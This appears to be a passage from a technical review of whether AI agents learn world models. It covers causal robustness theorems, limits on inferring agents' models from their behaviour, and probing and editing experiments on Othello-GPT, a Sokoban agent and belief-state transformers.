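The new bets are much more informative than the original ones about an agent that hardly ever fails, but much less informative about a mediocre one. When $p = 0.7$, exactly 60 openings in 100 pushes are about 65 per cent as likely as exactly 61. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 could therefore choose 60 and lead the engineer to an estimate of 0.60. Longer goals don't help, because with 1,000 pushes the robot could make the same mistake at 600. The original bets expose this error because 60 or fewer openings in 100 happen only about 2 per cent of the time.

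Lu and colleagues report an even larger advantage over the original bound, but their comparison is not quite fair because their $n$ counts pushes, while the $n$ in the original formula is goal depth, which is about twice as large. Using the same number in both formulas makes the original bound about 1.4 times too big. With this corrected, the new bound is still far tighter when the failure rate is low.

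### The true probability as an input

The certification algorithm requires the true value of $p$, which Lu and colleagues call an anchor, as an input. It queries the robot about each pair of neighbouring numbers, computes which values of $p$ are compatible with the answers at the chosen $\delta$, and issues a certificate if the true value is among them. For transitions that always or never happen, a separate algorithm checks the robot's choices and then returns the true value it received as its "estimate".

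Lu and colleagues reply that a simulator, logged data or a targeted measurement can often supply the anchor, and that for other transitions the estimate itself comes from the robot's choices alone. They are right that some outside evidence is necessary, since one can't tell from a robot's choices whether its model is true. But an engineer who knows $p$ doesn't need the bound, because she can subtract $p$ from the estimate to get the exact error. The bound is useful when she doesn't know $p$ but has other evidence that the robot's failure rate is low. The algorithm doesn't provide that evidence, because it uses only the robot's first action and doesn't test whether the robot would go on to complete the pushes.

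The anchor also ties a certificate to one environment. If the robot moves to a building where the door opens on two pushes in ten, someone has to measure the new door before the algorithm can withhold the old certificate.

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues built ten agents, each planning from a model based on 4,000 random steps, in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. At 100 repetitions, the algorithm certified 7 per cent of the sampled transitions at $\delta = 0.01$ and 29 per cent at $\delta = 0.1$. The certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, but this is weak evidence for the method because the algorithm selects transitions by comparing the agent's choices with the truth.

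In a second experiment, set in a maze with 625 cells, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers had placed both at certified transitions. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops. This links certification to useful behaviour, but the agent planned from an explicit model, so bad planning was to be expected wherever that model was bad. Lu and colleagues also count a test based on Atari games as support, although the mean error at $\delta = 0.01$ rose from 0.028 at $n = 10$ to 0.053 at $n = 100$, whereas the theory predicts that it should fall.

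### Wrong models that explain the same behaviour

Outside the certified transitions, an engineer might look for a model in which the robot's choices make sense. Lu and colleagues' result on incorrect models puts a lower limit on the error in such a model. Suppose the best policy achieves a ten-step goal 80 per cent of the time, and the robot achieves it less than 40 per cent of the time. Any model in which the robot reaches at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate must then misplace at least 1.7 per cent of the probability for some action in some state.

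The theorem also states that one can always construct such a model, but the published proof assumes that the model exists and only bounds its error. Some behaviour fits no model of the kind the theorem covers. For example, if a robot bets on more than eight openings in ten when offered one pair of lights, and on at most two when offered another, no single value of $p$ makes both choices good. For the frozen robot in a new building, a suitable model does exist, although it is wrong.

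Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail certification. The robot may have the wrong probability for the door, or it may have the right one but be bad at working out which bet is better given that probability.

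## Theorems on agents that cope with a changed environment

A guarantee about an agent's world model in one environment applies only to that environment. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorems concern agents that continue to perform well when their environment changes. The theorems involve cause and effect because two models can make the same predictions about an undisturbed environment and still disagree about what happens when someone intervenes in it.

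### Two causal models that fit the same data

Suppose the robot can't see the lock from the mail room, but it can see a lamp that is usually lit when the door is locked. Let $X = 1$ when the lamp is lit and $Y = 1$ when the door is locked. Each equals 1 on half of all mornings, and they are equal on 90 per cent of mornings.

| | Door unlocked | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 0.45 | 0.05 |
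| Lamp lit | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Two kinds of wiring could produce these figures. The lamp's circuit might power an electric lock, so that $X$ causes $Y$, or the bolt might press a switch that turns on the lamp, so that $Y$ causes $X$. In both cases a loose contact causes the disagreements.

A *causal Bayesian network* represents such an arrangement as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution, which is $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ for the first wiring and $P(y)P(x \mid y)$ for the second. Both products give the probabilities in the table above, so nobody can tell which wiring the building has by observing ordinary mornings, however many they observe.

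If an electrician intervenes by forcing the lamp on, the rest of the network stays the same. The first network still makes the lock depend on the lamp, whereas the second does not:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.9 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.5.$$

Taking the corridor amounts to a bet that the door is locked. It saves one minute if the door is locked and wastes two if it isn't, so the average gain is $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ minutes, where $p$ is the probability of a locked door. After the electrician's visit, a robot with the first model expects to gain 0.7 minutes and accepts the bet. A robot with the second expects to lose 0.5 minutes and refuses. On ordinary mornings with the lamp lit, both would accept. (Agents trained to imitate experts can make similar mistakes by relying on correlations.)

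The true answers in the two buildings differ by 0.4, but the training data from both buildings are the same, so a robot that only watches will learn the same thing in either one, apart from chance differences. Its coupling ratio for this feature is zero. A trainer who presses the lamp switch a few times can supply the missing information.

Richens and Everitt point out that observations after a shift may also reveal the direction of cause. Suppose the robot learns that a caretaker has begun to override the lock, so that the door is locked on nine mornings in ten. The lamp is now lit on 82 per cent of mornings if the lock controls it, but still on half of them if the lamp controls the lock. The robot can therefore tell which one controls the other by watching the lamp, without finding out whether the door was locked.

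### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a *utility*, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. For the delivery robot, utility could be the negative of the delivery time. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't refer to any other variable, such as forcing the lamp on or reversing its state. A *mixture* applies several interventions with fixed probabilities. They also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise one policy would suit every shift and the agent wouldn't need a model.

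Under these conditions, if an agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all environments those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, even indirectly. This includes variables the agent never observes.

Imperfect agents determine an approximate model. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every shift, one can recover probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

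$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable $i$. The error limit $\gamma$ is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Regret here is an absolute loss of utility, not a failure rate. The recovered graph may lack weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

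The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced environments. For example, suppose the weather changes how much the robot's delivery times vary but leaves every average the same. The weather then never affects which route is fastest on average, so the robot's choices contain no information about the weather.

A third theorem shows that a good enough causal model is sufficient for this kind of robustness as well as necessary. Anyone with a causal model that includes all common causes can calculate the best policy for each shift, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

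The post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition behind the result. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to account for how the outcome's immediate causes affect it. Those causes can also be disturbed, so the agent has to account for what affects them too, and so on back through the network.

### How a change of route reveals a probability

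Suppose an engineer knows the delivery times but not the wiring, and wants to find $\theta = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ from the robot's choices. She hides the lamp from the robot and announces a lottery. With probability $q$ she will light the lamp and leave the lock alone. Otherwise she will light the lamp and set the lock herself. The robot must choose its route knowing $q$ but not the result of the lottery.

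She first asks which route the robot would take at $q = 1$. If it would take the corridor, she makes "unlocked" the alternative in the lottery, and if it would try the door, she makes "locked" the alternative. In either case, the robot's preference must change at the value of $q$ that makes the total probability of a locked door 2/3.

| | Lamp controls lock | Lock controls lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Route at $q = 1$ | Corridor | Door |
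| How the engineer sets the lock | Unlocked | Locked |
| Total probability of a locked door | $q\theta$ | $1 - q(1-\theta)$ |
| Value of $q$ where the route changes | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Recovered $\theta$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |

She then repeats the procedure with the lamp forced off. If the lamp controls the lock, the answer changes from 0.9 to 0.1, which shows that the lamp is a cause. If the lock controls the lamp, the answer is 0.5 both times and the lamp matters only as evidence. In that case, she can learn how the lamp depends on the lock from the robot's choices when it sees the lamp. In a larger network, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works back to their causes, holding the other variables fixed as needed.

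A robot with some regret may change its route too early or too late. With the first wiring and a regret of up to 0.1 minutes, it could switch between $q = 0.70$ and $q = 0.78$, and the engineer would recover a $\theta$ between 0.86 and 0.95. Doubling the allowed regret roughly doubles the range for $\theta$, to between 0.82 and 1.

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each contained two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which could cause the other, and a choice between two actions. The researchers simulated imperfect agents by choosing the better action unless the worse one was within the permitted regret, in which case they chose at random. Even when this regret was 30 per cent of the difference in average utility between the two actions before the shift, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90 per cent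 of environments. Random guessing would get the direction of causation right half the time.

The result shows that in very small environments, the recovery procedure still works when the agents have a good deal of regret. It isn't evidence that training produces robust agents, because Richens and Everitt calculated the agents' choices instead of training the agents.

### Knowing what has changed

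The theorems assume that an agent has a policy for each shift, but not that it arrived at the policy in any particular way, so what they imply about coupling depends on how the agent adapts. Suppose one robot reads a notice about a change to the building and immediately picks a good route. If it can do this for every shift, its policy must already contain the causal model. Another robot explores each changed building for a month before settling on the best route. Its final policies across all the buildings would determine the same causal model, but it needn't have contained that model before it began exploring.

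Richens and Everitt draw their conclusion about agents from the first case, called *zero-shot* adaptation. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment with random decisions there, so making a good decision requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. If an agent learns after the change, its causal information may come partly from its new observations. The coupling is then partly direct, and success in the new environment doesn't show how much the agent knew when it arrived.

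Even in the zero-shot case, the theorems describe an agent that knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt reply that this makes the task easier, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could ignore an announcement, so the theorem would still apply to it. This is a good argument that a causal model is necessary, but it doesn't show that a causal model is enough when the shift is unannounced.

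Suppose the robot knows that the lock controls the lamp, and then the lamp jams on. If somebody tells the robot, it ignores the lamp and tries the door. If nobody does, it sees a lit lamp, infers a 90 per cent chance that the door is locked, and takes the corridor. It loses half a minute on average, even though it has a perfect causal model of the original building.

The robot can do better if it treats the jam as another hidden fact. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent belief that the lamp has jammed. On ordinary mornings the lamp is lit half the time, so each lit morning doubles the odds of a jam. After eight in a row, the probability of a jam is 72 per cent and the probability of a locked door is 61 per cent, so the robot starts trying the door. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* provides a general framework for this kind of planning, in which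 shifts are interventions on a causal model of an environment with hidden states. The robot will still never infer a jam if its model gives that possibility zero probability.

### Actions that change the environment

The 2024 theorems don't cover *mediated* tasks, which is Richens and Everitt's term for tasks where the agent's decision affects the utility by changing the environment. The theorems apply to choosing a route, since that doesn't alter the lamp or the lock. They don't apply to most robot tasks, because a robot that pushes a door or moves a parcel changes the situation it will face next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated tasks.

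*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a causal discovery algorithm and a worked example in which the agent's decision affects a variable $X$, which may affect another variable $Y$. In the calculation, the agent earns a reward when its decision matches $Y$. An intervention forces $X$ to 0 with probability $q$ and otherwise forces $Y$ to 1. An optimal agent changes its decision at $q = 5/7$, where both values of $Y$ are equally likely. If $\theta$ is the probability that $Y = 0$ when $X$ is forced to 0, then $\tfrac{5}{7}\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so $\theta = 0.7$.

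This version of the algorithm requires an optimal agent and a known utility function. It also doesn't recover the probabilities for variables that the decision affects directly. In the example, it finds how $X$ affects $Y$, but not how the agent's decision affects $X$. For a robot at a sticky door, it wouldn't recover the probability that a push opens the door, which the 2025 theorem about goals does recover.

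The longer paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), applies the results to sequences of decisions with hidden states and to environments with several agents. Under certain conditions, one robust agent's choices are enough to recover the whole causal model and calculate the best policies for the other agents.

### Shifts outside the network

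Some changes aren't interventions on the original variables. If the owners install a lift, the environment gains a variable that the old network lacks. Another case is *selection bias*, which would arise if a dispatcher started sending the robot out only after other couriers had complained about a delay. The caretaker's habits would be the same, but the robot would see an unrepresentative sample of mornings.

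These cases don't weaken the claim that robustness to interventions requires a causal model. But a robot that copes perfectly with every intervention on the lamp and lock may still fail when the lift arrives.

The theorems also assume a very robust agent, one that copes with interventions on every relevant variable and with every mixture of those interventions. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model. For example, a robot that has been shown to cope only with changes of caretaker may have learned nothing about what controls the lamp.

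### Why new goals demand less than new surroundings

In the unchanged building, the robot can handle new goals without knowing whether the lamp controls the lock. Suppose it delivers parcels to offices whose corridor routes differ in length. When the lamp is lit, the door is locked with probability 0.9, and trying it is worthwhile only if the corridor route takes more than ten minutes. Both causal models give this answer. They agree on every goal whose score depends only on the robot's route, the lamp and the lock, because the average score depends only on the joint distribution. Testing the robot on such goals, however many, therefore can't reveal which model it has.

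One intervention on the lamp distinguishes the models, as the corridor bet showed. To keep regret low across all interventions, even for a single goal, an agent therefore needs information that it would not need to succeed at any number of goals in the original building. The converse theorem shows that the resulting causal model is enough to handle other goals that depend on the same variables. In this setting, an agent that generalises across domains has the knowledge it needs to generalise across tasks, but the reverse does not hold.

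Task generalisation still requires some causal knowledge. If the robot could press the lamp switch and its goal were to get the door open, its choice would depend on whether the switch affects the lock. Richens and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that an agent that generalises across goals must have information about how its actions change the next state, but it needn't know which of two variables *in the same state* causes the other.

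Richens and colleagues relate this to a hierarchy of questions proposed by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation. The lowest level contains questions about association, such as how often the door is locked when the lamp is lit. The next contains questions about interventions, and the highest contains questions about what would have happened if something had been different. A theorem about this hierarchy shows that, in almost all environments, observations alone can't answer every question about interventions. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents' abilities may form a similar hierarchy, in which different kinds of generalisation require different amounts of causal knowledge.

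### Predicting an agent's choices in a new environment

An engineer who has studied an agent in one environment may want to predict its choices in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates what she can infer if the agent chooses whatever its causal model implies is best. The paper also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The engineer can observe those effects but not the model.

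The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects the outcome. In the training population, 40 per cent of patients are at level 1. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half do well with treatment 0. The developers then consider using the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1.

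For the other 60 per cent, the training data don't show what would happen at level 1, so a grounded model could contain any answer. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent with treatment 1, and from 20 to 80 per cent with treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so the AI would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it would choose treatment 0.

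According to the AI's model, the difference between the treatments could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The engineer can rule out a treatment only if this range lies entirely on one side of zero. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, she could have ruled out treatment 0, because there would have been too few unobserved cases to reverse the result.

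Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows the resulting limits on the advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model.

| What the engineer can assume | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and knows that the drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| As above, but its model may differ slightly from the training data | −0.55 to 0.88 |
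| As in the first row, but it pursues a goal closely correlated with the intended one | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| It is grounded and knows that 90 per cent of the new patients are at level 1, but not why | −0.55 to 1 |
| It is grounded and knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 to 1 |

The last row follows from a general theorem. If the AI knows which variables have changed but nothing about how, the engineer can't rule out any decision without further assumptions, however much training behaviour she has seen. The AI still has a particular model and may behave consistently in the new hospital, but she can't identify that model from its past choices alone.

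The theorem is compatible with the 2024 results because those use an agent's choices under a huge range of interventions, while Bellot and colleagues consider an engineer who has seen only one or a few environments and must predict the rest. The ambiguity also affects the AI, which may have learned the wrong model because both models fit its training data.

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour even when the environment doesn't shift. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair from the agent's point of view if, under the agent's model, a patient's expected outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. They prove that the agent's behaviour in the training environment is always compatible with a model in which the decision is fair, so an engineer can't establish from behaviour alone that the agent "intends" to be unfair.

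If she correctly assumes which variables share hidden causes, she can narrow the limits on the AI's future choices. Experiments can also narrow these limits. If the AI is also grounded in a trial where doctors fixed every patient's blood pressure at level 1, and the new patients are otherwise similar, she can calculate which treatment it will choose.

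## Experiments that read and alter the model inside a trained network

An agent's choices reveal its world model only if the agent is competent enough to act on it. Researchers with access to the network can instead examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Richens and colleagues concede that this approach may find knowledge their own algorithm misses, for example in an agent that models its environment well but plans badly.

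### How to read a network and test the reading

Suppose a single network turns the delivery robot's camera images into wheel commands, and an engineer wants to know whether it carries the state of the lock. She records the activations $x$ on many trips and notes each time whether the door was really locked. Then she trains a linear probe, which answers "locked" whenever

$$w \cdot x + b > 0.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the answers match her notes, and she checks the probe on new trips.

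A high score alone doesn't show that the robot has learned anything, so the engineer trains the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, or on the raw image. A network with random weights still passes on much of what the camera sees. If a lit lamp usually goes with a locked door, a probe on the untrained network might predict the lock by detecting the lamp. Only the amount by which the trained network's probe scores higher is evidence of learning.

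She must also find out whether the robot uses the information. While the door is open and the robot is running, she adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations until the probe classifies the door as locked. If the robot then takes the corridor, that pattern of activity influences its route. She repeats the test with random vectors of the same size, because any large disturbance might send the robot the wrong way.

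### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

The network, Othello-GPT, is a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Its only input was a list of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

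The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Two-layer probes got 1.7 per cent wrong at best, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers because the network partly restored the original board. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

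Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board from the network's activations after all. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white.

| Probe | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0 |
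| Two-layer: black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

(Guessing whatever a square most often holds at that point in a game scores 61.8 per cent.)

The linear probe for colour failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $c$ be 1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $c \cdot t = 1$. A linear probe can add $c$ and $t$ but can't multiply them; a two-layer probe can do both. In the 2022 experiment, the probe therefore probably computed some of the structure that appeared to be in the network.

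Richens and colleagues make the general point that, because researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two jointly. The usual safeguard is to allow only simple probes, as Li and colleagues do in their 2025 definition.

With the simpler code, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's internal board by adding one vector in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

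In the first half of a game, the network usually computed the board in an earlier layer than the legal moves, as Nanda and colleagues had also expected, since the moves depend on the board. From about the thirtieth move, it increasingly settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several mechanisms in parallel.

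How well a network tracks the board also depends on its training. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on championship games, the best two-layer probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. The cause could be the narrower range of skilled play or the small amount of data, only about 140,000 games. Networks trained on such games also do poorly in tests based only on their behaviour.

In a more recent replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, and accuracy reached 99 per cent in a test the researchers call unsupervised grounding. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture, and because the test was unsupervised, the structure it found is less likely to have come from a probe.

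### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that, unlike Othello-GPT, has a goal. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without an explicit world model. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

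For every square of the warehouse, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the activations for the square in question. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the raw picture of the warehouse rather than on an untrained network, and these did far worse than the probes trained on the activations.

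Together, the answers for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends as the agent computed, and they improved when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps. In some specially designed levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was shortest and three when it was longest, as one would expect if it was searching along the corridor.

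To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a vector pointing down the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes over 200 levels of each type.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
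|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors used as a control diverted the agent about three times in ten, which makes the 56 per cent success rate for the box's route in the first layer less impressive.

This is good evidence that the agent has plans and acts on them. The evidence for a world model is less direct, because the labels for the probes came from the agent's own later behaviour. A finished route for a box implies where the box will be after each push, but it doesn't show how the network calculated the effect of a push.

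A probe couldn't have revealed this either. An engineer trains a probe by contrasting cases, such as mornings when the door is locked and mornings when it isn't. The rules of Sokoban were the same in every level, so there was nothing to contrast. The same is true of the frequency $p$ with which a caretaker locks the door, if the robot has only ever had one caretaker. Probes are therefore suited to facts that change while the agent runs, so they measure direct coupling, and studying what training fixed in the weights requires another method.

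In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights themselves in a network of the same design. Its activations form 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square. The researchers could read the plan from 59 of these channels without a probe. For instance, a high number on a square in a "down" channel for boxes means that the agent will push a box down from there.

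Some of the weights between channels extend a route by one square in the direction of the push. Others put negative values at walls and other obstacles. These values stop the route and can erase its last few squares so that another can form. Together, the weights encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a transition function.

To test whether the network depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had stored from the previous step. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The main findings held in four more separately trained networks.

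### Belief states in transformers

In Othello and Sokoban, the input determines the state of the board. When part of the environment is hidden, an ideal observer keeps a belief state instead. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in small transformers.

Suppose a caretaker follows a three-day rota. He leaves the door unlocked on the first day, locks it on the second, and tosses a coin on the third. A robot knows the rota but not which day it is. (Shai and colleagues use the same process, with zeros and ones in place of doors, to illustrate their theory.)

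Let $\eta$ be the list of probabilities that the coming day is an "unlock", "lock" or "coin" day. For each observation $x$, let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a day of type $i$ produces $x$ and leads to a day of type $j$. After observing $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

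The robot starts with a probability of 1/3 for each day and finds the door locked. A lock day always leaves the door locked, a coin day does so half the time, and an unlock day never does. So the odds that the day just past was a lock day rather than a coin day are 1/3 to 1/6, or two to one, which gives the lock day a probability of 2/3. The day after a lock day is a coin day, so the probability that tomorrow is a coin day is also 2/3.

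| Mornings so far | Next is "unlock" | Next is "lock" | Next is "coin" | Chance of a locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Locked | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Locked, unlocked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Unlocked, locked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Locked, unlocked, unlocked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlocked, locked, unlocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same forecast for the next morning, but if the door is then unlocked, their forecasts for the morning after are opposite. A robot that remembered only its forecast for the next morning could not tell the two cases apart. This is an instance of the theorem that hidden states require memory.

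Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief assigns a probability to each state, and when they plotted every belief the observer could reach, the points formed a fractal inside a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the three probabilities, which reproduced the fractal with an average squared error of about 0.0004. A map fitted to a fifth of the data worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map put every point in the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

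Another process produced two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed. Here many distinct beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't require, though they could be read linearly only from all the layers combined.

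Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. As with the colours in Othello, a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

The researchers did not edit the beliefs, and they say they did not directly test whether the network uses them for Bayesian updating. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), examined how such a network arrives at its beliefs. *Attention*, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions, performs a calculation that can be interpreted as movement among beliefs. Partway through the network, the activations form a different fractal, and they match the ideal one only in the final layer. The follow-up describes the mechanism, but again for a process with three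 hidden states.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Probing alone is weak evidence that a network uses the information a probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes probing as correlational and relatively coarse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the point on activations from truthful and deceptive answers to factual questions. It divided the activations into features, altered groups of them and compared the effects with those of altering random groups. Many of the features the probe relied on seemed to be mainly readouts that did not drive the behaviour.

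An edit can also seem successful because the test was too easy. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that an edit to a model that predicts many steps ahead must produce the intended sequence of later states, not just change the immediate reading. It also recommends comparing the edit with edits aimed at the wrong target. The Othello experiments checked only the next move, while the Sokoban experiment checked a whole route. However, the Sokoban researchers renewed part of the edit at every step, so the new plan did not have to persist on its own.

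### Whether the method is circular

Richens and colleagues have a more basic objection to interventions. Researchers edit a network's supposed world model and check whether the network then behaves as it should if the world had changed in that way. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that behaves appropriately under every such change must already have a causal world model. Using this behaviour to establish that the agent has a world model therefore "risks circular reasoning".

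No direct reply to this criticism seems to have been published. The closest is the 2025 paper on definitions, which calls interventions an important validity check on a probe but doesn't discuss the criticism.

The charge would be right if researchers assumed the consistency, but they measure it and sometimes don't find it. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move with vectors from earlier probes. The vectors for box movements worked 82.5 per cent of the time, but those for the agent's own movements worked only 20.7 per cent of the time. In Othello, the labels came from the rules of the game, so the researchers had fixed what each pattern of activity meant before they looked at the effect of changing it. In Sokoban, the labels and the test both came from the agent's behaviour, so they are less independent. This is another reason to treat the Sokoban result as evidence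 of a plan first and of a world model second.

The theorem also concerns changes to the environment, whereas these experiments change the network. Suppose the engineer edits "locked" into the robot's activations and the robot takes the corridor. She has shown that it would respond properly if it represented the door as locked, but not that locking the door would make it form that representation.

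### Checks outside the training distribution

Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and the network's predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it could not have memorised. They also edited the network's internal representation of the board in 1,000 cases to create positions that legal play can never reach. The edits reduced the average number of errors in predicting legal moves for those positions from 2.59 to 0.06.

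The network can therefore use its representation of the board in positions unlike any in its training. But the researchers wrote those positions into the representation by hand, and the rules stayed the same. The network gets information about the current board from the list of moves, but it learned the rules only through training. If players agreed that diagonal lines no longer counted, a network with frozen weights would have no evident way to track the new game.

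The tests of the Sokoban agent are closer to deployment conditions, because Bush and colleagues changed the levels. The probes still found sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go round it in all five examples shown. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples shown. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. A delivery robot with the same fault would avoid a newly locked door but might keep taking the detour after somebody unlocked it.

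These examples were made by hand and don't provide success rates. The agent also formed plans in levels where it was not present, but the probes predict its future behaviour, and in those levels there was no behaviour to check the predictions against.

Taufeeque and colleagues got their network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept long routes from fading. The learned effects of a push carried over to the larger board, but the agent needed the adjusted weights to use them over that distance.

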